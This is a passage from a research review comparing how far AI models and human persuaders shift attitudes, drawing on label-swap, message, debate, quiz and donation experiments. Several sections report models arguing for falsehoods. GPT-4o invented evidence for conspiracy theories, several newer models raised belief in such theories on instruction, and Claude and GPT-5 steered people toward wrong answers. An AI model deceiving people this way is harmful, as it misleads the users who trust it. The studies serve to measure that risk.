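They also suggest that influence from an AI may last longer than influence from people, because earlier research found that conformity to other people's views fades within about three days. That comparison is weak because conforming to a group's opinion differs from hearing arguments in a conversation, and the experiment had neither a human persuader nor a group that believed the chatbot was human.

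### Why the results differ

The table lists the conversational experiments that assigned the label at random.

| Experiment | Topic | Stated human source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theories and other claims experts reject | Expert | No significant difference |
| *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Student, journalist or trainee social worker | Human label better by 5.88 points |
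| *Artificial Influence?* | False or unsupported beliefs | Expert or fellow respondent | Expert better than fellow respondent; ChatGPT not significantly better |
| Tomaino | Matters of opinion | Fellow participant | AI label better |

The choice of human label probably explains part of the disagreement. An expert has credibility that a fellow participant lacks, and so is harder for the AI to match. If Tomaino is right about persuadability, an expert may also resemble an AI, since few people expect to change a specialist's settled view. People might then argue about equally little with either. Boissin and colleagues' text analysis is compatible with this. Participants used a slightly narrower vocabulary when they thought they were writing to an AI, but the words they used to connect arguments or express certainty did not differ significantly.

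Still, *Artificial Influence?* included a fellow-respondent label, and the ChatGPT label was not significantly more persuasive than that one either. The kind of question may matter more. No statistic can settle whether morning exercise is better, so much depends on whether a participant comes up with reasons of her own and what they are. On voter fraud or vaccine safety, the model can present evidence she has never seen and can't easily answer, so arguing back may do less to protect her belief.

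Disbelief in the label can hide part of a real effect, but it is a less likely explanation. In Boissin and colleagues' expert group, about a third of those who wrote enough to classify suspected an AI. If the label affected only the other two thirds, an estimate of 1.4 points would correspond to an effect of about 2 points among them, well short of 5.88.

The paper on the COVID-19 experiment attributes the difference between its results and those of Boissin and colleagues to the personal stakes of health and to a public that had become warier of chatbots by the time of data collection. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't separate them because the topic and the date changed together, as did the language model and the number of rounds. Lu and colleagues' favorable ratings of AI also come from an earlier period, at least in the experiments that credited Google's Bard and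 PaLM 2, which Google has since replaced. If attitudes toward AI drive these label effects, a result from one year may not hold in the next, and researchers would have to keep repeating the comparison.

### Equal shifts through different processes

The AI and human labels can produce the same average shift for different reasons. Suppose people trust a human expert more, which adds 3 points to the shift under the human label, but also argue more with a human, which subtracts 3 points. The label effect is then zero, and a researcher who looked only at the ratings would conclude that it makes no difference whom people think they are talking to. But if the AI's reputation improved, the AI label would produce the larger shift, because people would trust the AI more than before while still arguing with it less than with a human.

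To detect this, researchers have to record what participants do during the conversation, and few have. The results disagree. Tomaino found less counterarguing under the AI label. In the COVID-19 experiment, participants reported how much they had looked for flaws and thought of objections. They reported slightly more under the AI label, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.06). The disagreement may come partly from the measures, since Tomaino and Jung examined what people wrote, whereas a questionnaire also picks up objections people kept to themselves.

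If people resist an argument less when it is credited to an AI, the two sources would differ even if the same model wrote every reply. This would undermine the first premise of the parity argument, because a person who made the same case in the same chat would meet more objections and change fewer minds. A critic could object that listeners test an AI's arguments less, without claiming that there is something wrong with AI as such. The objection would apply equally to a human speaker whom nobody thought worth arguing with.

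Whether arguing back less is bad depends on which counterarguments people drop. Some expose a weak claim, while others only help people keep a view that goes against the evidence. Someone who stops defending a conspiracy theory and listens may be thinking better than before. It looks worse when people lower their guard because they are mistaken about the source. Lu and colleagues' participants thought ChatGPT was less intent on persuading them than a human was, and in Tomaino and Jung's experiments the model was explicitly instructed to persuade. An accurate "AI" label doesn't correct that mistake, and may encourage it, unless it also states what the AI has been instructed to do.

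## Messages written by AI against messages written by people

To estimate the production effect, which label-swap experiments don't measure, researchers give some readers an AI's text and others a person's, tell neither group who wrote it, and compare how far their attitudes move. The estimate is best when readers assume a person wrote the text, as most did at first. In late 2022, when Hui Bai and colleagues asked about authorship for *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, about 94% of the people who had read an AI's message thought a human wrote it.

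The two sets of texts usually differ in content, length and style, and researchers can't tell from this design which difference matters. Length is an obvious candidate. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), in which AI and human persuaders tried to influence people's quiz answers, the AI's messages were much longer. Word count statistically accounted for part of the AI's lead when the researchers considered it alone, but not when they considered it alongside other features.

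This is not a serious flaw for the parity argument, because the argument's first premise is about what a person would actually have written, including its length. A bigger problem is that the result depends on whether the human writers are amateurs, campaign professionals or people who believe in the cause.

### Amateurs and professionals

Bai and colleagues ran three experiments with 4,829 Americans. In the first two, OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 wrote 50 messages in favor of a public smoking ban and 50 in favor of an assault weapons ban. For each policy, the researchers also recruited 50 supporters online, gave them the same instructions and promised $100 to whoever wrote the most persuasive message. The third experiment had no human-written arguments, so the direct comparison between AI and human writers includes only about 1,600 participants.

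The table shows how many points further each kind of message moved readers than an unrelated text did, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Policy | AI message | Human message | AI message picked by a person | AI minus human (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban | 3.62 | 3.36 | 5.04 | 0.26 (−1.60 to 2.12) |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.81 | 2.35 | 2.35 | −0.52 (−1.74 to 0.70) |

Neither difference is significant, but the effects are so small that a large relative difference could go undetected. The human messages moved readers by about 2.7 points. A rough pooling of the two experiments puts the AI messages 0.3 points lower, with an interval from −1.3 to 0.7 for the difference (AI minus human). The AI messages could therefore have been anywhere from half as effective as the human ones to a quarter more effective.

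People chose each "picked" message as the most persuasive of five AI drafts. Across both policies, picked messages did 0.94 points better than unpicked ones, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Real campaigns choose among drafts, whether AI or people wrote them, so an average over 50 unselected messages may understate how persuasive either kind can be.

For *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had eight US political consultants write 18 messages on vaccine mandates, deportations and whether US elections are rigged, three for each side of each issue. GPT-4 wrote messages of about the same length. The researchers told it to write some of them as a Democrat or a Republican would, to test whether people are easier to persuade in their own party's language. Of the 4,955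 participants, a control group read no messages and the rest read one per issue.

GPT-4's messages were not significantly more persuasive overall when written in the voice of the reader's party than when written plainly. Both versions often did better than the consultants' messages. The table shows the differences in points on a 100-point scale, where a positive number means GPT-4 was more persuasive.

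| Position argued | Plain GPT-4 minus consultants | GPT-4 in the reader's party's voice minus consultants |
|---|---|---|
| US elections are rigged | 4.14 | 6.69 |
| Deportations are a good solution | 3.39 | 4.88 |
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response | 6.27 | 5.94 |
| US elections are not rigged | 0.86 | −1.58 |
| Deportations are not a good solution | −0.07 | −1.13 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | 1.49 | 1.15 |

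GPT-4's lead comes from the first three rows, which are positions of the American right, and all eight consultants were Democrats. Their right-leaning messages were no shorter than their left-leaning ones, so they don't seem to have put in less effort. But they may have been worse at arguing for things they don't believe, as Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge. Messages in favor of deportations normally come from people who work for that side, and the experiment included no such people.

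The last three rows are a fairer test, and none of their differences is significant. Judging by the p values, each of the plain GPT-4 estimates could be off by two or three points in either direction. The consultants may also do better in their ordinary work, where they can spend weeks on a message and write it as a group. Each position had only three messages, so one weak draft could also shift a result considerably. The experiment supports the claim that GPT-4 was in the same range as these professionals at their own kind of work, but not that it was better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that AI can match human experts in writing static text.

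By the time of this experiment, in late 2023, readers had become more likely to suspect that an AI had written what they read. Over 22% of those who read GPT-4's messages thought so, but so did 25% of those who read only the consultants' messages. This suspicion probably doesn't bias the comparison much, since it was about equally common in both groups.

### The same writer with and without an AI

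Another way to match the AI with a person is to compare two texts that express the same person's opinion. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked British adults to write a paragraph giving their opinion on a political proposition. An AI model then wrote another paragraph from the person's rating, notes or draft, and the person could edit it until it reflected their view. Writers changed the AI's version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time.

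In June 2026, 7,996 other people rated the propositions before and after reading some of these paragraphs. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved their ratings 1.41 points further than the human ones. The advantage depended on how much the AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer. Earlier readers had, for example, found the AI-assisted writers more confident and much more informative. The advantage was 2.87 points where the AI had changed such impressions a lot, but it was not significant where the AI had changed them little.

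Röttger and colleagues suggest that the persuasive advantage comes specifically from these distortions. However, they did not assign the amount of distortion at random, and the AI changed impressions most when the person's own paragraph was weak. Part of the 2.87 points may just be the difference between competent and poor writing. They also asked writers for an opinion, whereas Bai and colleagues offered a prize for persuading people, so the human baseline here is probably lower.

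### The average across studies

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, combined 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The studies used different scales, so the researchers converted each result to a standard measure called Hedges' g:

g = J × (M_AI − M_human) / SD

Here M_AI and M_human are the average outcomes in the two groups, SD is the pooled standard deviation (how much individual outcomes vary within the groups), and J is a correction for small samples that is slightly below 1. A positive g means the AI was more persuasive.

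The pooled g was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If individual ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, this is an AI advantage of half a point, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.3. That interval is too wide to establish a tie, because single political messages often have small effects. Its upper end is nearly as large as the whole effect of the human messages in Bai and colleagues' experiments.

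The results also varied between studies. Hölbling and colleagues report an I² of 76%, which means that about three quarters of the variation among the 12 results goes beyond what chance differences between samples would produce. The interval around the pooled g is for the average effect, so the result of any one study could lie well outside it. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true difference in a new study could plausibly be a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction, or about 6 points on the same scale.

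To explain the disagreement, the researchers looked at the AI model, the topic, and whether people read a single message or had a conversation. None of these had a significant effect when tested alone. When the researchers put all three into one regression, it accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. In that analysis, the AI did better relative to people:

- in conversations than in single messages (by 0.49 standard deviations)
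- on health than on politics (by 0.22)
- when the model was a version of GPT-4 rather than Claude 3.5 or 3.7 (by 0.24)

These figures are weak evidence. The 12 results cover only seven combinations of model, topic and format, and the regression has six coefficients, so it would fit almost any set of results fairly well. Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be overfitted. The regression also ranks GPT-3 above GPT-4, which is hard to believe. No model was tested on the same topic in both formats, so the apparent advantage of conversation depends on comparing studies that differ in other ways too.

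The seven studies also measured different outcomes. Most measured attitudes, but one measured whether people followed advice in a quiz, and another measured how effective readers thought a message was. The labeling experiments showed that people's opinion of a text can change while their attitude to the policy stays the same. None of the seven studies measured values.

### Why the average dates quickly

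An average over past studies depends on which AI models those studies used. Hölbling and colleagues' search ended in May 2025. Five of their 12 results came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nearly half of the participants came from one study, which found no significant difference between a Claude chatbot and campaign advertising.

With newer models, members of the same research group got a different result. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested four models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in August 2025. Conversations with the models raised the share of participants who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 points for a short video of a human advocate. This is not a clean test of the production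 effect, because a conversation and a video differ in much more than who produced the words, but the earlier study had the same weakness and found a tie.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report that newer models have also beaten expert humans in live conversation, and *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that they have beaten human-written donation appeals. AI's lead may grow more slowly for single political messages. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* found that each increase in model size added less persuasiveness than the one before, and the 1.41-point advantage in Röttger and colleagues' experiment is modest. Many people now write with an AI's help, which is also changing the human side of the comparison.

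### Facts and stories

AI and human messages could be equally persuasive for different reasons. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, readers rated the AI authors as better informed and more logical than the human authors, by about 3.5 points on a 100-point scale, and as less angry, by about 7 points. They rated the human authors as using more storytelling, by 9 points, and as somewhat more unique. Consistent with these impressions, words such as "I" and "my" made up 0.66% of the human messages and 0.01% of the AI ones.

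Readers who saw an author as factual and logical, or as original, tended to be more persuaded. From these associations, Bai and colleagues estimate that the AI messages gained about 0.4 points by seeming more factual and lost about 0.7 points by seeming less original. They advise caution because this kind of analysis has limited power to identify causes. For example, readers may call an author logical because they already like the argument.

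Suppose an AI's message supporting a smoking ban cites figures on secondhand smoke, a person's message describes his mother's asthma, and each moves readers by 3 points. The first premise of the parity argument seems to hold, since a person would have produced a shift of the same size, but the two groups of readers hold their new attitudes for different reasons. Readers of the AI's message should reconsider if the figures turn out to be wrong, and readers of the person's message should reconsider if he made up the story.

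In an exploratory analysis, Bai and colleagues found that the AI messages had more effect on readers who already supported the policy. The effect was about 3 points larger for someone whose initial support was 80 than for someone whose initial support was 20. The human messages showed no such pattern. If this result holds up, the AI messages did relatively more than the human ones to strengthen existing support and less to win over opponents, even though their average effects were similar.

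A defender of the parity argument could reply that this difference counts in the AI's favor, because persuading people with facts is at least as legitimate as persuading them with a moving story. That depends on whether the facts are true and whether readers examine them. Readers' impression that an author is well informed doesn't establish either, and Gallegos and colleagues had to correct GPT-4o's factual errors before they could use its messages. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) treats it as an open question how far AI models persuade by deception, which could include leaving out inconvenient facts as well as stating false ones.

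Chu and Liu (2024), in *Can AI tell good stories?*, found that ChatGPT's stories often persuaded readers about as well as stories by people, and that readers generally argued less against ChatGPT's stories. The text itself seems to have caused this difference, unlike in Tomaino and Jung's experiments.

How a message persuades may affect what people do as well as what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), researchers instructed AI models to use different strategies in conversation. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting them to act, for example by signing a petition. If human writers get more people to act by telling personal stories, they could collect more signatures than an AI even if the two tie on a 100-point attitude scale. The experiment compared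 only AI strategies, so it doesn't show whether human writers have that advantage.

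## AI against expert human persuaders in live conversation

Good persuaders can use more of their skill in conversation than in writing, because they can find out what is holding the listener back and respond to it. This might give experienced people an edge over an AI. *This House Debates AI* describes 100 six-turn debates between an older model, Llama 3.1 405B, and 20 experienced human debaters. Five raters judged each anonymized debate. The AI won 51.2% of its debates and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters on average score.

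Those raters judged who had argued better, not whether they had changed their own minds. Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitude change, used newer models, and found a clear lead for the AI. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people, and registered their plans before collecting data. In the first three experiments, a human or an AI argued for one of ten stances on UK policy. In the fourth, the human or AI asked for donations to a charity. Participants did not know whether their partner was human.

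### Who the human persuaders were

The table shows how many points further the AI moved people's attitudes than each human group did.

| Human group | Background | Preparation and rewards | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Members of an online survey panel | No selection for skill | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | Practice in the tournament, cash prizes | 5.6 |
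| Elite debaters | Competitors in world championship debating | About five practice conversations with real participants, cash prizes | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 career conversations | Issues a week in advance, £140 an hour, cash prizes | 5.9 |

The experts could choose their issues and research them in advance, and they could earn cash bonuses of up to £1,000. Skill helped, since the AI's lead over the debaters was little more than half its lead over random laypeople. But the canvassers, despite their experience, did about as well as the winners of an online tournament, moving people 6.9 points more than a neutral conversation did.

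Persuaders within a group differed very little. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so even a debater better than 97% of the others would be only about 1.4 points above the group's average. They found no individual who was more persuasive than the AI, but debaters averaged fewer than 20 conversations each, too few to measure one person's skill precisely.

The human persuaders' choice of approach doesn't explain why they lost, either. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the AI's lead over them was 6.0 points.

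### Slowing the AI down

The gap between the AI and the debaters depends on the analysis. The 4.6-point gap in the table comes from a model that pools the first three experiments and estimates a single average effect for the AI. Within the first experiment, the only one that included uncoached debaters, the gap was 6.0 points. The 6.0-point figure is more comparable to the results that follow, which also compare persuaders within a single experiment.

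In the second experiment, 43 debaters used a coaching tool before they competed again. It let them practice against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. Afterward they were still 4.1 points behind the AI. Coaching may have narrowed the gap by about 2 points, but the second experiment had no uncoached debaters, so the improvement could also have come from another difference between the two experiments.

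The same experiment included an AI that wrote as slowly and as briefly as a debater. Adding a delay was easy, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely, so Hackenburg and colleagues corrected the target every day with this formula:

target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the data already collected. If E is 51 words and the model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the data, the new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring the model's final average down to 51. The average lengths therefore match over the whole experiment but not in each conversation.

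The unrestricted AI moved people 13.9 points more than a neutral conversation did, averaged over the first two experiments. Subtracting each gap from 13.9 gives a rough estimate of the others' effects.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Approximate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 13.9 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 9.8 |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | 9.7 |
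| Uncoached debaters | 54 | 95 | 7.9 |

The slowed AI and the coached debaters tied, to within about 1.7 points either way. The first premise of the parity argument therefore looks sound for the slowed AI, because a well-prepared human would have produced about the same shift. But people who use a chatbot get the unslowed AI in the top row of the table, which produced a shift of 13.9 points. A coached debater produced about 70% of that, leaving about 4 points that humans in the experiment did not match. Whether it matters morally that those points come from speed and volume is a separate question.

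Participants also rated the slowed AI 7.5 points higher on human-likeness, and a 294-word reply in under a second must have made many people suspect a machine. Varying what the AI could write and how fast therefore also changed what participants believed about their partner, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the AI's output alone. The label-swap experiments on conversations give conflicting results on whether an AI label helps or hurts, so it is hard to say which way this biases the result.

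### Why volume seems to matter

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI is more persuasive than the human experts because it fits more fact-checkable claims into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12.

Two findings are consistent with the idea that claims drive persuasion. First, slowing the AI mainly made it seem less informative. Ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much the participant had learned each fell by about 11.8 points, while ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by 6 to 7. Second, claim density predicted persuasion among both human and AI persuaders. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the figure was about the same for the human groups alone.

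When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the humans' disadvantage shrank to 0.9 points, with an interval from a disadvantage of 3.0 to an advantage of 1.1. The number of claims could therefore account for the AI's whole lead, but the interval is also consistent with an AI advantage of up to 3.0 points that the number of claims doesn't explain.

The returns from additional claims diminish quickly. If the slowed AI's 12 claims produced its whole shift of about 9.7 points, each added about 0.8 points on average. The unrestricted AI's 25 extra claims added 4.2 points, or less than 0.2 each. A human persuader with time for only a dozen claims can therefore produce most of the unrestricted AI's shift.

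This is good evidence that volume matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims. Slowing the AI also changed the length of its messages and the pace of the conversation. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count when the researchers put both in the same model. Even so, they can't tell whether each claim adds a little, whether more claims make it more likely that one will suit the listener, or whether people take a long list of points as a sign of a strong case. Long, rapid messages may also give listeners less opportunity to object.

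*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* offers a different explanation for an AI's lead, at least in a quiz. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely" than human persuaders did, and this statistically accounted for part of its advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found that their AIs used fewer such words than the humans did, and that adjusting for them did not reduce the AIs' lead.

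### Donations

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found that facts that change people's attitudes may not get them to act, so one might have expected human persuaders to do better when the goal was action. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, participants could donate any part of the bonus to Save the Children.

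The charity suited the canvassers, whose firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, which earlier work had found effective for getting people to act.

Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised donations from the bonus by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1). The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated gave more. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers.

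This is strong evidence that the AI's advantage extends beyond answers on a rating scale, but weaker evidence about fundraising in general. The money was a small bonus that participants had just received, and the researchers compared the model that had performed best in the earlier experiments with the average of 18 canvassers. The canvassers also had to type, although they are used to speaking with people.

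### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people rated their attitudes again, typically ten months after the conversation.

| | Right after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders' effect | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4) |

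After ten months, most of the effect had disappeared for both the AI and the human persuaders. The AI retained about 14% of its effect and the humans about 5%, but the intervals are too wide to show that the AI's influence fades more slowly. The AI did still have a small lead. The follow-up also makes it less likely that participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since that kind of politeness would probably have faded by then.

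In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what participants gave this time.

A shift of 1.9 points on a policy question falls far short of a change in someone's values, which none of these experiments measured. In most cases, though, the result comes from a single conversation per issue, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

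### Typed conversations between strangers

Typing probably handicaps people more than any other feature of these experiments. Debaters took 95 seconds over each message. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, they could have said nearly 240 words in that time, not far short of the length of one of the AI's messages. If the AI leads because it produces more words, a spoken conversation might remove much of its lead, although an AI can also speak, and a listener can't skim.

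The chat system also restricted what human persuaders could prepare. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and prevented human persuaders from typing while their partner was replying. A campaigner with ready-made answers could deliver far more claims than the debaters did and would be a closer match for the unrestricted AI, but the experiments included no comparable group.

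All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. A friend or a family doctor starts with trust that a debater or an AI lacks. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that an advantage over strangers may not extend to people the listener already knows. Experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might also do better than the groups the researchers tested.

The participants were volunteers who earned about £12 an hour and often took part several times. The AI's lead held in participants' first sessions and in 45 of 49 subgroups. But few people outside a paid study would spend 14 minutes typing to a stranger about policy.

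### Accuracy and suspicion

An AI that persuades by presenting more facts might seem less worrying than one that persuades by flattery. In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford welcomes persuasion by facts and evidence, but he also describes the pessimistic view that persuaders who can't find suitable facts will make them up. Which view is right depends partly on whether listeners notice when facts are made up.

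Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments mostly did not notice when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 (where 1 is a perfect correlation) with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot, and about as strongly with their being persuaded.

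These are correlations, and the researchers didn't assign anyone to hear falsehoods. The correlations also don't show that AI is less truthful than people. Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less so.

The important comparison for the parity argument is how much more persuasive humans and AI each are when arguing for true claims than for false ones. If this advantage is large for humans and small for AI, both could shift beliefs by the same amount on average while human persuasion did more to keep beliefs accurate. Measuring this advantage requires questions with known answers, which questions about political attitudes don't have.

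### Steering quiz answers

The first experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* had 1,242 participants. Some took a quiz while chatting with a persuader, who was either a human or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The quiz had ten questions on trivia, common misconceptions and forecasts, each with two possible answers. For each question, the researchers secretly told the persuader to argue for either the correct answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded, and quiz takers earned money for correct answers.

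Quiz takers followed Claude more often than they followed the human persuaders, by 3.5 percentage points when it argued for correct answers and by 10.3 points when it argued for wrong ones. The table shows the effect on quiz scores.

| Persuader | Score when steered toward correct answers | Score when steered toward wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
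| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Claude lowered people's quiz accuracy by 15.1 points when it misled them and raised it by 12.2 points when it told the truth. The human persuaders changed accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, so a truthful persuader could raise accuracy by at most 29.8 points, while a deceptive one could lower it by up to 70.2. As a share of those limits, Claude corrected about 41% of the errors and overturned about 22% of the correct answers, while the human persuaders corrected 26% and overturned 11%.

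By this rough measure, both Claude and the humans were better at spreading truth than falsehood, and the difference was proportionally somewhat larger for the humans. The researchers did not test that comparison, and the choice of questions could easily have produced it. The evidence is firmer that Claude was more persuasive than the humans when arguing for either truth or falsehood, so whether it helped or harmed people depended on which side it was told to argue.

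In a follow-up experiment, the model DeepSeek v3 was not significantly better than humans at persuading quiz takers to choose correct answers, but quiz takers followed it toward wrong answers more often (34.7% against 28.2%). This comparison is less reliable because the human results came from the first experiment.

Claude's initial lead of about 13 points also shrank by about one point with each question, almost entirely because people became harder for Claude to mislead. Human persuaders did not become less persuasive. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% sure of a correct answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Those who had the same experience with a human persuader followed that person about as often as before.

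### Advisors with a record of being wrong

The quiz suggests that people learn to distrust an AI that misleads them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants discussed five reasoning questions with the same advisor. On the first four, the advisor was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

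In the third experiment, the AI argued for the wrong answer on the fifth question, which was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Among participants who had learned the correct answer after each earlier question, 67% switched to the wrong answer if the AI had been right on those questions and 21% if it had been wrong. Without that feedback, 38% switched if the AI had always been right and 48% if it had always been wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

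The fourth experiment used OpenAI's GPT-5 and added human advisors, who were ordinary participants rather than experts. Everyone received feedback. Across all five questions, participants ended up with the answer their advisor argued for 83% of the time when the advisor was the AI and 65% of the time when it was a human. Half the advisors argued for the truth on the final question, which makes it possible to measure how much truth helped the AI and the human advisors.

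| Advisor | Success arguing for the truth | Success arguing for a falsehood | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 65% | 33% | 32 points |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 15 points |

The human advisors' truth advantage was clear, and GPT-5's was marginal (p = 0.06). The difference between the two advantages was not significant (p = 0.27), so these results don't establish that truth matters less when an AI is talking. The data are compatible with a much larger truth advantage for humans, and also with a slightly larger one for the AI.

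The difference is still worth taking seriously, partly because the human advantage seems to depend on sincerity. The researchers assigned positions at random, so some advisors had to argue against the answer they themselves had given. These advisors succeeded 74% of the time when the assigned position was true and 26% when it was false. Advisors who argued for their own answer succeeded 56% of the time when it was true and 43% when it was false, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that people find it hard, mentally or socially, to argue well for something they think is false.

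An AI may not share people's difficulty in arguing for what they don't believe. GPT-5 abandoned its assigned position in none of its 702 conversations, while human advisors did so in 39 of 614. This probably depends on the model, because in the earlier experiments, which used the same set of questions, the older GPT-4.5 gave in during 4.6% of the conversations in which it had to defend a falsehood. The experiment also did not include expert persuaders, who may be much better than ordinary people at defending positions they don't hold.

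As in the quiz, people held an AI's mistakes against it more than a person's, so they were not simply more gullible toward the AI. If GPT-5 had always been right before, 90% of participants followed it on the last question, compared with 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, and the effect of past accuracy differed significantly between AI and human advisors (p = 0.002). Participants needed feedback to judge the AI this way here, and outside an experiment nobody reveals the right answer after every conversation.

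Jones and colleagues pooled the AI conversations from all four experiments and estimate that truth gave almost no advantage when participants were 50% confident in their own answer, but an advantage of about 17 percentage points when they were 90% confident. People tend to consult an AI when they are unsure, which is when they are least able to notice a false answer.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

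Quiz questions are a poor guide to beliefs that people care about. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. In the first three experiments, the researchers used an automated fact-check to assess the theories and judged 91% of them false.

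In the first experiment, participants talked with a version of GPT-4o that had no safeguards and was allowed to invent evidence. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it, and the sizes of the two shifts did not differ significantly. The standard version of GPT-4o complied just as readily, with shifts of 11.9 and 12.9 points. One participant rated the theory that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behavior at 49 before the conversation and 99 after it. A second conversation, which corrected the false claims, lowered the rating to 10.

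Participants also rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them. But in the first experiment, large changes in belief were more common when the AI argued against a theory (16% of people moved at least 40 points) than when it promoted one (7%). After the researchers revealed the deception and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims, average belief ended up below where it had started. However, participants heard the correction right away, which rarely happens in ordinary life.

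These experiments show that an AI can be about as persuasive arguing for a falsehood as against it. None of them included human persuaders, so they don't show that a human in the same chat would have been any different, and a skilled propagandist might be equally persuasive on both sides.

The AI's instructions made a large difference. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect when promoting a theory fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when arguing against one stayed at about 11. Part of the reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which it did not argue for the theory. The remaining effect is harder to prevent because the AI could still mislead people with true but selective claims. Checking each sentence for accuracy would miss this, and claim density does not distinguish these claims from honest ones.

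Newer models differed sharply when told to promote a theory. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points, while GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other way, and belief fell by 14 points. Listeners' own judgment can't explain this contrast, because the researchers assigned people to the models at random. How well AI persuasion tracks the truth therefore depends heavily on how a company trains its model and what the person deploying it asks it to do.

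People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the same experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the share willing to post in its favor fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude and Grok promoted one, that share rose by less than 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant. Both models had moved private belief by more than 20 points.

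## Personalized persuasion by AI and by people

A canvasser who learns that a voter rents a flat and has two children at the local school can talk to her about rents and schools. People often personalize arguments like this, but it is slow, and a campaign can't afford to study every voter and write to each one separately. An AI can write a different message for every listener at almost no cost, and many early warnings about AI persuasion focused on this ability.

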